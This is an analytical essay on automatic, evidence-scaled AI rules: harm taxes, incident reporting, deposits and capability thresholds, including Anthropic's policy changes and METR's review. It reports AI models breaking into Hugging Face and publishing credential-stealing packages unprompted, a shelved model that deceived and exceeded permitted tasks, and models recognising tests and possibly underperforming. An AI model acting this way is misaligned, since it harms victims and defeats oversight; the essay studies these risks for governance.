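The formal argument is in McKitrick (2011), *A simple state-contingent pricing rule for complex intertemporal externalities*, revised from a 2008 working paper. The best tax on a tonne of carbon dioxide depends on how much the tonne will warm the planet, how long that will take and how much damage the warming will do. Nobody can observe these things when the tonne is emitted, but the current temperature is measurable and already reflects earlier emissions. The paper derives a way to convert this measurement into an approximation of the best tax. In its numerical examples, the approximation follows the best tax closely whether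 that tax rises in a straight line or a curve.

A much simpler case shows the idea. Suppose one more tonne raises the temperature by b degrees, and each further degree does harm equal to a × T, where T is the warming so far. The right charge is then

charge = a × b × T.

If a and b are constant, the right charge doubles whenever T doubles. A tax proportional to T will therefore rise at the right pace even if nobody knows a or b. But its level will be right only if the multiplier equals a × b, and someone has to choose that multiplier. McKitrick's multiplier of 20 put the tax close to the median damage estimate in a 2005 survey by the economist Richard Tol. If the correct multiplier had been 200, the tax would have been a tenth of the right amount every year.

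The tax therefore starts at a level based on assumed danger and then changes with the evidence. McKitrick accepted this in his exchange with Murphy. He replied that every climate policy relies, at least implicitly, on a guess about damage, and that his tax would be more likely than others to move in the right direction afterwards.

### Hsu's market in future tax bills

The law professor Shi-Ling Hsu added a way to find out what people expect the tax to become. In his version, which he describes in an article for the Cato Institute, the tax follows six measures:

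- global mean temperature
- days of unusual heat or cold
- extreme rainfall and drought
- sea level
- ocean acidity
- strong hurricanes

The government would also auction a limited number of permits, each exempting its owner from the tax on one tonne in a particular future year. If traders expected the tax to be $30 in 2036, they would pay about $30 for a 2036 permit, discounted for the wait. The price would therefore be a forecast of the tax and, through it, of the climate. Someone who thought other traders were underestimating the danger could buy permits while they were cheap.

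*Information Aggregation in a Prediction Market for Climate Outcomes* (Aliakbari and McKitrick, 2017) analyses such a market mathematically. According to McKitrick's summary, the market's forecasts would be unbiased, but they would be certain to reflect all the available information only if scientists strongly agreed. This is a significant limitation for AI, where experts disagree widely.

Permits that exempt their holders from an AI tax would still have a major advantage, because their price could rise as soon as traders learned that models were escaping from tests, long before any losses reached the index. However, many of the best-informed traders would work for AI companies and know about problems the public did not. The market would also underprice the risk of the worst disasters, since a tax exemption is worthless to people who die in them.

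No government appears to have adopted the temperature tax, with or without the permits, so the case for it rests on theory and simulation, with no record of how companies or politicians would behave under it. McKitrick wanted the tax to replace other rules on carbon emissions, but in a foreword to his 2013 paper, the economist David Henderson wrote that no government was seriously considering relying mainly on a uniform carbon tax.

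### What an AI index could count

To build an AI version, a legislature would have to choose an index, a formula, an averaging period, a starting rate, a cap and an auditor. The index is the hardest choice. Hsu recommends one that nobody can manipulate and everyone can measure reliably. Temperature qualifies because an oil company can't change a satellite record. But AI developers hold the logs of what their models did, and they may be the only ones who know that something went wrong.

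**Verified losses** are the closest measure of external harm. An agency would investigate each reported loss, decide whether AI caused it and put a value on it. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration already keeps a database of deaths, injuries and damage from extreme weather, with reports from 122 field offices. Hsu worries that each office may collect the figures in its own way. Such inconsistency would be a bigger problem for stolen data than for destroyed houses.

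To avoid deciding which losses AI caused, the agency could count all losses of a certain kind, such as those from cybercrime. Hsu defends this approach for prediction markets because a trader can forecast hurricane damage without knowing how much of it climate change caused. It works less well for a tax on AI, because the rate would rise if humans committed more cybercrime and might not change if AI agents merely took over crimes that humans used to commit.

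**Insurance claims** have the advantage that insurers check them before paying. But claims also depend on how many people have insurance. Hsu describes how researchers correct for this when studying storms, by dividing insurers' payments by the share of property that is insured. Suppose insurers paid $30 million for AI losses in a year when 60% of such losses were insured, and $20 million the next year, when 20% were. Payments fell by a third, but the corrected estimate of harm doubled from $50 million to $100 million.

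An AI index would badly need this correction, because insurers are now excluding AI from many policies. But the correction can't work for harms that nobody can insure against, because there are no payments to scale up, and those are the harms that need it most.

**Reported incidents** are the candidate measure of harm that governments have done the most to prepare for. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that include incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

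### What the reporting laws miss

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

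OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but it's not clear that the EU AI Act required it to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the law and AI think tank LawAI, explains that "property" in the Act's definition of a serious incident seems to mean physical objects, and the break-in damaged none. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the incidents to be reported, but the guidelines are not binding. The Act may not apply to a model that a developer uses only internally.

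The same article describes two other incidents involving OpenAI's models. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. The other incident, in June, was a breach of an Australian government health portal, and OpenAI has not said whether it reported it. Of the three incidents, an index of EU reports would therefore have included one, missed the RubyGems incident, and possibly missed the portal breach.

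California's law would have done worse. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. But three of the four categories of incident require physical harm to have already occurred, although at least $1 billion of damage also qualifies in one of them, according to LawAI. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which a developer can't judge with confidence. The law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

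California may fix this. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). His order calls for a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover models escaping control.

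LawAI recommends reporting escapes and autonomous cyberattacks whether or not they do harm, and letting the state add categories by regulation. This would clearly help regulators know what is happening, but it would complicate a tax based on the number of reports, which could jump when the definition widened even if AI had become no more dangerous. The auditor would have to recalculate earlier years under the new definition or keep a second count under the old one.

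New York's reporting duty begins on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, but the public won't be able to see the reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California also keeps individual reports out of its public records, though from 2027 it will publish an anonymised summary each year, leaving out anything that might reveal trade secrets or weaken security. A tax rate could be tied to the totals in those summaries, but neither taxpayers nor critics could check them.

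### From the index to a tax bill

Once there is an index, the formula can be as simple as McKitrick's. One possibility is

tax rate = starting rate + m × (average yearly harm / industry sales)

where m is a multiplier that allows for harm the index misses. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI companies have sales of $200 billion a year and that measured harm has averaged $2 billion. With a starting rate of 0.1% and m equal to 1, the tax is 1.1% of sales. If the auditor believes that the index catches only half the harm, m should be 2 and the tax 2.1%. The multiplier is still an assumption, but researchers could test it by surveying potential victims, which is impossible with an estimate of the chance of extinction.

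Averaging harm over more years makes the tax steadier but slower to reflect changes in harm. If harm jumped from $20 million a year to $2 billion, a three-year average would be $0.68 billion after one year, $1.34 billion after two and $2 billion only after three. A one-year figure would catch up sooner, but a single lawsuit or accident could push the tax up and down again before companies had time to respond. McKitrick could use a long average because climate trends build up over decades. AI harm may change much faster, so a shorter average makes more sense, even if the tax is less predictable.

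The starting rate matters most to people who expect the index to stay low for a while. McKitrick told environmentalists that a low starting rate should not bother them, because the tax would soon rise if they were right. That argument is less reassuring to people who expect AI to look safe until a sudden disaster.

A cap would limit the damage from a faulty index. It would also limit the tax's economic cost, which McKitrick notes grows with the square of the rate, so a 20% tax distorts the economy 16 times as much as a 5% tax. But setting the cap also requires a judgment about the danger. If the tax in the example could not exceed 20% of sales, the industry would never owe more than $40 billion a year, and any further harm after it reached that limit would not raise its bill.

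The auditor would need the power to find harm that developers had not reported. LawAI wants California's emergency services office to be able to demand records and testimony, order developers to investigate specific questions, and bring in outside experts to examine their systems. It also wants developers to keep evidence for five years and have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. These proposals are meant to improve safety reporting, but an auditor who set companies' taxes would need them even more.

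Aldy (2017) argues that no formula for adjusting a carbon tax can anticipate everything. He prefers scheduled reviews, in which officials consider a broad range of evidence before changing the rate, but accepts that an automatic formula and periodic reviews could work together. For AI, a review every few years could update the categories of harm and the multiplier. But each review would give both sides another chance to fight over how dangerous AI is, which the formula was supposed to prevent.

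### One index for a whole industry

McKitrick's tax uses the temperature to set one rate for every company, but each company pays according to its own emissions. A factory that emits 1,000 fewer tonnes saves the tax on 1,000 tonnes, so it has a reason to cut emissions even though its cut has no noticeable effect on the temperature.

An AI tax on sales would lose that second step, because sales do not measure danger. Suppose five companies with equal sales split a tax equal to the harm their industry causes. One of them could spend $20 million on the experimental safeguard from the earlier example and prevent $50 million of harm. This would cut the industry's tax by $50 million but the company's own tax by only $10 million, so the company would not buy the safeguard. It would need at least 40% of the industry's sales to recover the $20 million. A small, careless company could also raise everyone's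 tax while paying very little of the increase.

One solution is to charge each company for its own harm, but this gives it a stronger reason to hide incidents than a shared tax does. Suppose only the developer knows about an incident that did $5 million of harm, and reporting it would add $5 million to the developer's tax. If the auditor has a 10% chance of finding out anyway, hiding the incident saves the developer money on average unless being caught would cost it more than $50 million. Under the shared tax, reporting would cost the developer only $1 million, so a $10 million penalty would be enough.

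LawAI wants to encourage reporting by giving companies that report incidents protection from sanctions, as aviation regulators do. A tax on reported incidents would discourage it. The best solution is probably to keep safety reports separate from tax assessments. Companies could report near misses confidentially to a safety regulator without affecting their tax, while the auditor could estimate harm from victims' complaints, bank records, insurance claims and its own investigations. The index would be less complete, but developers would have less control over it.

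### A levy equal to last year's harm

Suppose the auditor could accurately measure the harm each company causes, and the developer in the three-worlds example owed an annual levy equal to the harm it caused the year before. The table shows what the developer would owe, in billions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
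| World B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| World C | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 500 | 500.06 |

In World C, the developer pays $60 million before the event. It then owes $500 billion but can pay at most $100 billion.

These figures are close to what strict liability would collect if every victim sued and won. The totals in Worlds A and B are slightly lower only because the levy for the fifth year is billed in the sixth. Like any charge on harm already done, the levy is the same in Worlds A and C until after the catastrophe.

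The tax's advantage over liability is that developers pay even when victims don't sue. In the earlier invented example, developers paid for only 12% of the harm they caused, or about $1.2 billion over five years in World B. If an auditor found 60% of the harm, the tax would raise $4.8 billion over the same period. The audit could include harms too small or too widely spread for anyone to bring a claim. To avoid charging developers twice, the state could subtract any damages they had already paid.

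The money from the levy goes to the government unless the law passes it on to victims, and the auditor has to make thousands of judgments that courts would otherwise make only when somebody sued. These drawbacks seem acceptable for common, countable harms such as fraud by AI agents, but for rare disasters the levy has almost all the weaknesses of liability.

### Deposits that start high and come back

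A charge can also start high and fall with evidence of safety. Murphy suggested reversing McKitrick's tax, which starts low and rises with evidence of harm. The reversed tax would start at $100 a tonne, and the government would cut it as tropospheric temperatures fell behind the IPCC's forecasts. Murphy wanted to see whether sceptics were confident enough to accept a tax that would fall if they were right.

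A refundable deposit goes further, because it can return money that a company has already paid. Economists have suggested versions of it since the 1970s. In 1990 Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed an environmental assurance bond, under which a company deposits enough money to cover the worst harm its project might do and gets the money back to the extent that the harm does not happen. The company can start without proving that its project is safe, but it loses money if the project does harm.

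Lemoine (2022) works out a detailed version for carbon dioxide in *Informationally Efficient Climate Policy*. A company would pay a deposit for each tonne it emitted and receive a "carbon share", which it could keep or sell. Each year the regulator would measure the damage from climate change and refund part of the deposit to whoever held the share, refunding less when the damage was worse.

The net cost of emitting a tonne is therefore the deposit minus the price of the share. Suppose the deposit is $125 and traders expect refunds worth $75. The company can sell its share for $75, so the tonne costs it $50. If new research convinces traders they will get back only $40, the cost of emitting another tonne rises to $85 at once, before the regulator has measured any extra damage. Hsu's permits would also show what traders expect, but they would not change the tax a company pays today.

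The deposit has to be large, because the regulator can't keep more than the company paid. Lemoine's ideal deposit would equal the harm from a tonne in the worst case, but his simulations suggest that two to three times the estimated harm would work nearly as well. In a survey he cites, 289 economists' estimates of that harm had a standard deviation of $339 a tonne, about three times their average. The regulator therefore has to rely on an assumption about danger when it sets the deposit, though it bases the refund on evidence.

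Paying first also solves a problem with taxing companies later for old emissions, since many will have gone out of business by then. AI companies could likewise go bankrupt after a disaster. Suppose the developer in the three-worlds example had to deposit $20 billion before releasing its models, and the state kept an amount equal to the harm the models did. The state could refund the rest after five years, or return a fifth of the deposit each year, minus the harm done that year.

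| | Kept if refunds come after five years | Kept if a fifth falls due each year |
|---|---|---|
| World A | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| World B | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| World C | $20 billion | $8.06 billion |

In World C, yearly refunds would return almost $12 billion before the catastrophe, because the first three years look safe. Holding the money longer protects the public better but costs the developer more. If tying up the money costs the developer 5% a year more than the deposit earns in interest, the cost over five years is $5 billion if the state refunds everything at the end and about $3 billion with yearly refunds. Either amount is far more than the $0.1 billion of harm in World A. A sceptic would see this as another charge for assumed danger, though a much smaller one than a $20 billion payment that is never refunded.

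A deposit can also make missing evidence count against the developer. A developer that loses its logs may pay less under a tax on measured harm, but it can lose money if it must pass an audit to get its deposit back. This is the strongest reason to consider deposits for AI, because developers hold most of the evidence.

Other parts of Lemoine's plan would transfer less well. His market gathers information about climate damage from companies and households all over the world, whereas a few laboratories hold much of the important information about AI. The owner of a carbon share could recover its deposit by removing the tonne from the air. A developer could perhaps do something similar by withdrawing a dangerous model, but not after publishing the weights, because it can't retrieve other people's copies.

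### Adaptive laws and automatic safety nets

Most current proposals for automatic AI rules would change something other than a developer's tax. Skladany's adaptive laws would work like decision trees, with a different set of rules for each way AI might develop. If AI turned out to harm children's education, for example, the law would restrict their access to it, with tighter restrictions for greater harm. If AI helped them learn, the law would increase public funding for it. Legislators could write both sets of rules now without predicting which one they would need.

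Skladany argues that this would give AI companies more certainty, since they would know in advance how events would change the rules. That is true only if the triggers are precise. Someone would have to decide which test scores count, how far they must fall, and how to separate the effects of AI from those of smartphones or school closures. He leaves many of the benchmarks for lawmakers and experts to work out, so his proposal is more a framework for writing contingent rules than a finished rule.

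OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* (April 2026) proposes cash payments, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI passes defined thresholds. The extra help would phase out once conditions stabilised, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI calls its ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

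As job losses rose, these safety nets would increase what the government pays, but not what developers pay. OpenAI separately suggests taxes on automated labour, but has not tied their rates to the thresholds that trigger the benefits. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* argues that AI companies should pay into the system. If their contributions rose automatically with the benefits, the scheme would become a self-scaling instrument, although it would respond only to lost jobs, not to break-ins, fraud or weapons.

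## Attaching duties to dangerous capabilities

A levy on measured harm costs the developer the same in Worlds A and C until the catastrophe. But developers can test what a model can do before anyone gets hurt. A capability trigger relies on those test results. If a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place before releasing it or developing it further.

Holden Karnofsky uses the term "if-then commitment" for a rule that attaches duties to a dangerous capability. He helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. His paper for the Carnegie Endowment works through the example of a model that helps novices make chemical or biological weapons. A company could adopt such a rule voluntarily, or a regulator could impose it.

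### From a threat to a duty

Whoever writes the rule must first name a threat, such as the making of biological weapons. Few people know how to make one, and few of those want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would offer the same help to anyone with access to it, including terrorists. Karnofsky accepts that the danger also depends on other factors, such as how easily people can get synthetic DNA. If governments controlled the materials tightly, expert advice alone might not be enough to make a weapon.

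Karnofsky sets the threshold at a model that would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. He counts a chance of success above, say, 10% as substantial, but leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. The choice of numbers still depends on an assumption about how dangerous AI is, because a 1% threshold would trigger the duty much earlier than a 50% threshold.

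The ideal test would ask two groups of novices to make and release a real weapon, with only one group using the model. Nobody could run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes some substitutes:

- Participants carry out laboratory tasks that are about as hard as the steps in making a weapon but use harmless materials.
- A human expert plays the part of a future model and advises novices by text message. Researchers note where the advice helps most and turn those exchanges into automatic tests.
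- The model answers questions about chemistry and biology.

Question-answering tests are the cheapest of these and were the most common when he wrote. A model that fails basic questions could not replace an expert, so these tests can show that a model is safe. Passing them doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. Once a model passes, its developer has to pay for harder tests or assume that the threshold is close.

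Tests can also underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. Testers may miss an ability that would appear with better prompts, extra training or more tools, or a model may score well because it memorised the answers to similar problems. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the duty begins when a model seems to be approaching the threshold. A wider buffer covers more of the dangerous models, but it makes developers pay for safeguards on models that could not have done the harm.

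A developer whose model crosses the threshold must prevent users from getting the dangerous advice and prevent thieves from stealing the weights. Hired attackers can test the safeguards against users by trying to get the advice themselves. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it, and would probably have to stop development as its models approached the threshold. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so developers that publish their weights might not be able to release a model that crosses the threshold at all.

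Somebody also has to judge the test results, and a developer that judges its own could lose a lot of money if it finds a dangerous capability. Suppose the required safeguards cost $200 million a year and a new model would earn $1 billion a month. If installing the safeguards delays the model by three months, the developer loses $3 billion in revenue, 15 times the yearly cost of the safeguards. Karnofsky thought that if-then commitments would eventually need outside auditors and the force of law. In September 2024, he imagined that regulators might be able to enforce well-tested commitments in as little as two years.

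### Computing power, capability and risk

A duty can also depend on how much computing power went into a model or on the model's estimated risk. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines each type of threshold and discusses its weaknesses.

| Type of threshold | What someone has to measure | What it tracks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Arithmetic operations used in training | The scale of the training run, and roughly what the model can do | Efficient methods can produce a capable model with less computing power |
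| Capability | Results of tests | What the model can do | Tests may miss abilities, and ability is not the same as harm |
| Risk | The probability and severity of harm | Expected harm | Nobody has a reliable way to estimate it |

A threshold based on computing power is the easiest to check, and a developer can work out the amount before training starts. But like a tax on a model's size, it doesn't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one who uses the same amount. A risk threshold is the most closely tied to the danger, but it requires an estimate that sceptics and worried people can't agree on. A capability threshold avoids part of that estimate, because testers have to find out whether a model could help with a weapon, but not how many people would try to make one.

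Some scientists also propose red lines, which are capabilities they consider unacceptable whatever safeguards the developer has. A developer that crossed one would have to stop.

Schuett and colleagues asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. They invited 379 people in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. The table shows some of the average answers, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

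| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| A developer whose model exceeds a capability threshold should add safeguards | 1.23 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
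| It is unclear which safeguards would be adequate | 1.13 |
| A developer that can't add adequate safeguards should pause | 0.83 |
| Computing power should define some thresholds | 0.28 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts mostly liked the if-then form but doubted that anyone yet had good enough tests or knew which safeguards to require. They were also less sure about pausing than about adding safeguards, although the rule gets its force from the threat of a pause.

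Respondents from the private sector were less keen on outside scrutiny. They gave an average score of 0.5 to the idea that developers should tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. The survey included no direct question about whether thresholds were a good way to govern AI, so it may overstate support for them.

### What the laws use as triggers

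The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used a threshold of 10^26.

Test results matter more under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to define tiers of risk, normally in terms of what a model can do, and to describe the safeguards each tier would need. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. A developer's duties can therefore rise with a test result, but the developer draws up the tiers and makes the first judgment about them.

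California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains their own capability thresholds and how they will apply safeguards in response to their assessments. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

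These laws largely require developers to write their own if-then commitments. None of them names a dangerous capability and the safeguard that must accompany it. The penalties are also small compared with the cost of serious safeguards. A Californian developer that skipped a $200 million safeguard it had promised would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. It could also change the promise, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

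### What Anthropic promised and what it dropped

The laws rely on companies' own commitments, so it matters how well companies keep those commitments when a model gets close to a threshold. Anthropic has the longest record. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause deployment and development as needed to keep its safeguards ahead of its models.

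A capability threshold has triggered stronger protections at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it calls ASL-3, including filters for dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. It did so because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons. A developer that waited for proof of crossing the threshold would have released the model without these protections.

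But Anthropic had also made some of its requirements easier to meet. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records several examples. In October 2024 the company decided that a model able to copy itself and survive without human help would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards, but would instead prompt more testing and faster preparation. The same revision lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop.

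The company gave reasons for each change. It argued, for example, that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a released model than to steal one. Some revision is also a good sign, since Karnofsky had expected many early tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived within a year or two. But the company was rewriting rules that it would otherwise have had to pay to follow.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the promise to pause with one set of plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do and another that it thinks the whole industry should follow. Anthropic does not commit to following the second set on its own. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the old promise as a brake and the only commitment that bound the company. The article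 also points out that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the promise and was valued above OpenAI by the time it was preparing to go public.

Anthropic's argument is that the risk to society depends on every developer. If it paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models:

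- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay as needed to match their precautions.

It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but that is not a commitment.

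Karnofsky had suggested a similar escape clause in 2024, which a company could include to release it from its commitments if a less careful competitor was about to overtake it. Anthropic has gone further by making its normal commitment conditional. Its old policy required it to wait until its safeguards were ready, while the new one requires it to wait only if it is well ahead or all its rivals are careful. It has not promised any delay in a close race with careless rivals, which is probably the most dangerous situation.

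This makes the policy a poor self-scaling instrument, even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would achieve little. A law that applied to every leading developer would solve much of the problem, and Anthropic says that third-party governance of all of them is probably the best way to implement its industry recommendations.

### The AI research threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for a highly capable model, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Faster research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner and leave less time to prepare safeguards.

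Under the Anthropic policy, a developer can cross this threshold in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or the developer could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the previous rate, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one, so if a year's progress were normally equivalent to using nine times as much computing power, it would become equivalent to using 9 × 9 = 81 times as much.

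Measuring this is difficult. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledges in its policy that the threshold has been hard to define. The July revision addressed a case in which AI greatly helps researchers but progress does not speed up, perhaps because other sources of progress are slowing. Anthropic decided that such a case would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement.

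*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that Anthropic, in its public risk report in August, estimated that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

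METR sent staff to Anthropic for over eleven weeks to investigate further. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main results:

- On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.
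- Models from all developers together had improved 1.4 times as fast.
- METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but was very unsure.

A threshold of two is well inside this range, so the evidence could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. A model can therefore reach a capability threshold without posing much danger yet.

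Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks in its filings. In early November, it warned in one filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It announced that it had met the threshold in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed on 10 November. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. On 9 November, Anthropic had said in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

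The two statements are compatible, and acting on an expectation has an advantage, because a developer that waits until its models have clearly doubled the pace of research may have little time left to install safeguards. But the trigger then depends on how much danger the company forecasts, and a more optimistic company with the same data could have waited.

Meeting the threshold calls for projects to tighten security, detailed logs of AI development, systematic tests of how Anthropic's models behave and better internal attacks on its own safeguards. Anthropic had already finished one of these jobs, an automated system for attacking its biological weapons filters, which it completed on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Meeting the threshold also makes an outside review compulsory if the company leaves important information out of a public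 risk report on highly capable models. It did not require Anthropic to stop work, and the company would have to delay its work only in the two situations described earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the original filing that the company will not slow down alone.

Outsiders also had trouble checking the decision. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work, but it had the right to remove confidential information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the public still has to trust METR's judgment on the kind of evidence that the experts in the survey most wanted outsiders to be able to verify.

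Outside review is still much better than none, because without it readers have only the company's own account. METR (2026) had judged in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a survey about model use whose small sample and broad questions revealed little about the overall risk.

### A release that OpenAI held back

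A test result can also stop a product from reaching the market. OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cited a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks.

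This is the clearest recent case of a company accepting a large commercial loss because of a test. OpenAI gave up a planned release in a very competitive market, although it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The model's behavior, rather than its capabilities, prompted the decision. Basing the decision on behavior may make the cost match the danger more closely, since a capable model that stays within its instructions is safer than an equally capable one that doesn't. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided how to respond. A company under more financial pressure might have decided differently.

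### Thresholds that models may already have crossed

Some people worried about AI argue that if developers had written if-then commitments in 2020, they would already have had to stop. A cautious developer might have promised then to pause if a model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals, and models have since done these things or come close. These people think companies should pause until safety researchers at least agree on what safeguards to use, because a pause should begin once a system looks potentially dangerous, even if not everyone is sure.

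It is easy in hindsight to choose conditions that have since come true, and a developer in 2020 might have chosen others, so thresholds that people actually wrote down make a fairer test. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed five red lines, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce. One was that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Another was that none should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

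Two years later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The known losses were small, but the red line concerns what a system can do, and a model that can break into a well-defended technology company can probably cause serious losses elsewhere. Anthropic had meanwhile been unable to rule out that its models could help people make weapons. The leading developers still kept releasing more capable models.

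Perhaps the scientists set their thresholds too low. Anthropic reached that conclusion about its own threshold for self-copying models, and no catastrophe followed when models became better at hacking. More worried people would reply that developers always find a threshold too low once they reach it. Either explanation could be right in a particular case. But if developers can raise a threshold whenever a model approaches it, the duties attached to it will cost them little, however capable their models become.

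### Models that recognise tests

A capability trigger works only if models perform in tests as they would in use, which is becoming harder to guarantee. The UK's AI Security Institute replayed the scenario in which an Anthropic model had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so attacks may have fallen only because the models suspected a test. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra also reported more signs that the model could tell when it was being evaluated.

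A model that recognises a test of its behaviour might behave well only while someone is watching, and one that recognises a test of its ability might deliberately do badly so that the developer never has to add the safeguards. Testers can make deliberate failure harder by training the model to do its best on the task, which Karnofsky recommends anyway to uncover hidden abilities. In tests of behaviour, they can't simply ask the model to be more honest about how it behaves when nobody is watching.

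The Anthropic policy warns that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers consider whether their models have tampered with much of the key evidence. By then, AI systems may be doing a lot of the safety analysis.

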